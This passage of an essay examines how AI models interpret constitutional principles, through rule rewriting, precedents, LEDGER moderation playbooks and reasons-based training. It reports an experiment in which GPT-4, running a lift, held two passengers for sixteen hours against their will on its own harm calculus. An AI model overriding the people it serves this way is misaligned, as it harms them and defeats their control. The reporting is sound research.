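The selected revisions greatly reduced disagreement on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had held out. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. With twelve readings of each conversation, the average would be about 0.413 if exactly one reading dissented every time, and about 0.033 if one reading dissented in about one conversation out of twelve and the rest were unanimous. The average for each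 of the other four rules fell below 0.1.

However, all twelve readings came from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, so the experiment does not show that differently trained models would agree about the new wording. The researchers' other results suggest that agreement between models is quite different from one model's consistency across reading instructions. The rule on universal equality caused more disagreement among the five models than any other rule, yet Qwen's verdicts on it hardly changed with the reading instruction. The researchers chose to rewrite the rule on torture because it was among those on which Qwen's verdicts varied most, but the five models had been unanimous about it in 76 percent of conversations.

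Rewriting can also lower disagreement by changing what a rule requires. The torture rule originally told a chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The selected revision only tells it not to promote or condone them. (The paper's text reverses the two versions, but its figure and its list of original rules both give the duty to oppose as the original.) Judges can easily disagree about whether an answer to a request for a spreadsheet formula opposes torture, but not about whether it promotes torture. A neutral answer about how the Inquisition questioned prisoners might break the old rule and satisfy the new one. Two of the other four selected revisions similarly turned a duty to respect people's rights into a ban on violating them.

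Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. For one version of the reinforcement-learning method, which trained on all five rules together, most found no substantial change in any rule. They were unanimous about the revised rules on risks to humanity but less sure about the torture rule. The method without training did much worse. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges can easily check whether an answer contains a song, so this revision scores well on agreement even though it has little to do with the original rule.

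### Deciding by example

A city that may not find the right words for a rule could collect decisions instead. A precedent is an earlier decision that serves as an example or rule for later cases. In common-law countries such as the United States, courts generally have to follow precedents even when they would have decided differently. If an official rules that an electric scooter may not enter the park, both gates can apply the ruling to the next electric scooter without a shared definition of "vehicle". The ruling also gives some guidance about electric skateboards.

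Precedents can supply part of the grounding that definitions lack, because each one connects the rule to a particular thing rather than only to more words. Caputo uses this point to criticise AI constitutions made up of abstract principles. A model told to be "just" has to work out what justice means from its training data, so it is hard to predict how it will apply the word in a new situation. Caputo therefore argues that developers should supplement each principle with human decisions in a range of illustrative cases.

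This could also make it easier for people to agree on a policy. Caputo borrows the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, people may agree that an online service should treat children differently from adults but disagree about why. Caputo suggests asking members of the public to propose principles for AI and then decide sample cases under them. If people who started from different principles reached the same decision, a developer could use it without settling which principle was right.

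Researchers at the University of Washington have worked on a collection of this kind, with funding from OpenAI. As Caputo describes the project, they started with legal questions posted on Reddit and showed legal experts several possible AI responses to each one. One question was about a legal strategy for a mobile game company, and the responses ranged from a warning that the request broke the rules to specific advice. The experts explained which responses they preferred and which facts would change their minds, such as many of the game's players being children.

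A language model then varied each question, changing one such fact at a time, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond to each version. If their judgments change when only a player's age rises from 17 to 18, a model can learn that this difference matters. Two of the researchers, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, have also proposed case law grounding, a method that uses past decisions to guide new ones by people or AI.

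When Caputo wrote most of the essay in spring 2024, the team had not yet trained a language model on its collection. Caputo has since started working with the team. More recent evidence is mixed. In the ModerationBench tests on Bluesky posts, examples of past decisions worked about as well as written instructions for one model but made another model flag many more harmless posts.

Any such method faces the difficulty that two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Caputo recounts Hart's example of a man who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is how to behave. The boy cannot tell whether it matters which hand his father uses, or whether he should put the hat back on when he sits down. Similarly, the interpreter at one gate might conclude from the ruling on electric scooters that the park bars anything with a motor, and the interpreter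 at the other that it bars anything faster than a person walking. They would disagree about bicycles. A ruling that admits electric wheelchairs would rule out the first reading, much as an axiom rules out interpretations, but other readings would remain.

In the Washington project, experts decide which differences matter. Caputo objects that this excludes everyone else's views and would prefer to infer the important differences from the public's decisions about many varied cases. That might represent the public better, but it would require far more decisions, and people would still have to choose which cases to vary and how.

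### Adding clauses to a fixed policy

Written clauses can state which features of a case matter. LEDGER, a system from Badhe and Tiwari's *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), learns such clauses from examples without changing the official policy or the model that applies it. A second language model writes a "playbook" of about ten clauses based on that model's mistakes on several hundred labelled examples.

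Each clause has an identifier, a verdict, and descriptions of when it applies and when it does not. For example, clause S2.B1 of one playbook classifies swearing as normal speech when people use it for emphasis, in jokes about themselves, or in stories. The clause does not apply when someone swears to insult a particular person. For each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions before violations. If no clause applies, the model follows the official policy alone. It must also name the clauses behind each verdict.

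The order matters because a clause that corrects some errors can easily cause others. Badhe and Tiwari first tried an unordered list of corrections with no limits on when each applied. On 500 social media posts, the list corrected 89 wrong verdicts but made 96 right ones wrong, so the model became less accurate. LEDGER avoids some of this damage by counting how many verdicts each clause corrects and how many it makes wrong. It keeps clauses that pass several tests, rewrites those that fail, and deletes those the model never uses. Clause S2.B1 corrected 19 verdicts in training and made three wrong, so LEDGER kept it.

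LEDGER was tested on posts from Twitter and Gab (HateXplain), on Social Bias Frames, which includes many jokes that rely on stereotypes, and on consumer contracts that lawyers had checked for unfair terms under a European directive. Each task had three possible verdicts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

| Test | Macro-F1, policy alone | Macro-F1, with playbook | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled |
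|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (500 posts) | 58.9 | 68.4 | 79 | 37 |
| Social Bias Frames (350 posts) | 69.5 | 73.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Consumer contracts (350 clauses) | 74.9 | 86.0 | 46 | 9 |

The gains range from 4.2 to 11.1 points. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning clauses from examples at all, rather than from LEDGER's particular method. A model that rewrote the whole playbook three times and kept the best version scored 67.1 on HateXplain, too close to LEDGER's 68.4 to distinguish them with 500 posts.

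On HateXplain, the playbook also reduced the share of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model wrongly called hate speech, from 41 to 17 percent. On Social Bias Frames, this share rose from 7 to 19 percent, but that is an increase of only three posts out of 27 relevant ones.

If the goal is for different systems to apply a policy in the same way, the most interesting test uses models that had no part in writing the playbook. Badhe and Tiwari developed the HateXplain playbook using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then gave it unchanged to Google's Gemma 4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Gemma's score rose from 58.3 to 65.0 and GLM's from 52.9 to 67.9. The gap between the best and worst of the three models shrank from 6.0 points to 3.4. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the playbook instead of Gemini 4, the gap was smaller still, at 2.4 points, though all three scores were slightly lower.

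Models that match human labels equally often may still judge the same posts differently. With the playbook, Gemini matched the human labels on 69 percent of posts. Two models with that accuracy could disagree with each other on as many as 63 percent of posts if they made their mistakes on different ones. Real models probably share many of their mistakes, but Badhe and Tiwari did not measure how often the models agreed with one another.

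The clause identifiers help auditors find the source of a decision. They are less reliable as evidence of how a model reached it because, as Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge, a model's output naming a clause does not prove that the clause caused the verdict. The clauses also contain new terms to interpret. For example, two models could cite the clause on "benign in-group camaraderie" but classify different jokes as benign.

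A playbook can also change a policy in practice while the official text stays the same. Under the HateXplain policy, content that demeans people because of their ethnicity or immigration status is hate speech. Clause S1.B4 of the playbook assigns the milder label "offensive" to abrasive stereotyping of demographic or migrant groups if the post contains no severe slurs, calls for violence or claims that the group is subhuman. The policy's writers might well consider such stereotyping demeaning. The clause brings the model's labels closer to those of the people who labelled the posts, who may not have read the policy as its writers intended. The policy's owners can at least see the clause and reject it, which would be much harder if a model had learned the same exception during training.

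### Giving reasons instead of more rules

The main AI developers have recently been moving away from detailed rules. Anthropic's constitution used to be a list of short instructions, but the company now describes it as a statement of how Claude should act and why. When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, it said that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

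The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the material was quite different from the test. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

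These results suggest that a model can learn decided cases too narrowly. If the gates learn only that the park bars electric scooters, they may have no basis for deciding whether to admit a delivery robot. If they also learn that the city wants to protect people on foot, they can at least base the decision on whether the robot is dangerous. But such training is unreliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

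*Teaching Claude Why* also tested whether models behave well, which is different from whether differently trained models agree. The experiment with reading instructions offers some indirect evidence on agreement. When He and colleagues told their panel of models to follow a rule's purpose rather than keep to its text, agreement rose for three of the five rules and fell for the other two. The rules did not state their purposes, so each model had to infer them. A constitution that gives reasons would remove some of this guesswork and might produce more agreement than the experiment found.

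A model that understands a rule's purpose can still make a terrible decision. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. In the scenario, a deadly virus was spreading outside, and a couple who seemed not to know about it wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and refused to move. Sixteen hours later, one passenger was crying and both had tried to force the doors, but GPT-4 still would not let them out, reasoning that confinement was less harmful than the virus. A firm rule to open the doors whenever passengers ask would have prevented this without requiring the model to weigh harms.

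Human judges have made similar mistakes, because an interpreter who relies on only a few broad values can find an argument for almost anything. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Caputo reports Sunstein's view that Justice Holmes went wrong by reasoning from the general principle of public welfare without testing it against more specific principles and earlier cases.

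Firm definitions also make an interpreter's behaviour easier to predict. In a 2023 experiment that Caputo describes, Anthropic researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers finer control over its behaviour. They also recognised a "potentially huge problem" with the general principle, because it leaves AI systems to decide what is good for humanity. They expected a model's answer to depend on its training data and to vary with language and era.

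Firm definitions may be best where a mistake would be serious and people can describe the prohibited act clearly. Elsewhere, it may be best to rely on the reasons behind the rules. OpenAI's revised Model Spec takes roughly this approach and directs models to serve what people value, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. In the park, the city could ban everything that needs a number plate and explain that it wants to protect pedestrians. The gates would almost always agree about cars, but they would have to use judgment about skateboards and might still disagree.

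### Consistent interpretation and correct interpretation

If both gates turn away wheelchairs, their interpretation is consistent but almost certainly not what the city meant. He et al. acknowledge that their rewriting method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author intended. Two copies of the model that controls the lift might have made the same decision for the same reasons.

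The city can recognise the mistake about wheelchairs because it knows what it wanted. With a skateboard, there may be no correct answer until somebody with authority gives one. Hart compared a judge to the scorer in a game, who applies the scoring rule but does not make it. Players accept the scorer's decisions even though scorers make mistakes, because otherwise they could not finish the game. An official's ruling on skateboards likewise gives both gates an answer to follow. The ruling might be unwise, but the city can overrule it later.

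Such an authority needs to know which cases are doubtful. A panel of differently trained models could help by referring any case on which they disagree. The authority should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, since the panel would never refer a case that all its models got wrong in the same way. Someone then has to publish each decision in a form that every system uses, such as a precedent or a new clause.

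The authority might sometimes do better to abolish a rule than to interpret it. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), which He and colleagues cite, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on "annoying" assemblies because it was too vague. Ontology editors also retire terms that are beyond repair. He and colleagues suggest that AI developers could adopt a similar doctrine for vague principles. The rule that an answer must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit would be a good candidate for removal, since no reading instruction brought the average entropy below 0.57.

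Interpreters and the public also need grounds for accepting the authority's decisions. As He and colleagues point out, elections, judicial review and public records constrain people who make and apply laws, while AI developers have no comparable safeguards. The same developer typically writes the principles, chooses the model that interprets them and does the training. To involve the public, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a constitution. One participant proposed that AI should have emotion and another that it should not have human emotions, so Anthropic's staff still had to decide which proposals to use and how to word them.
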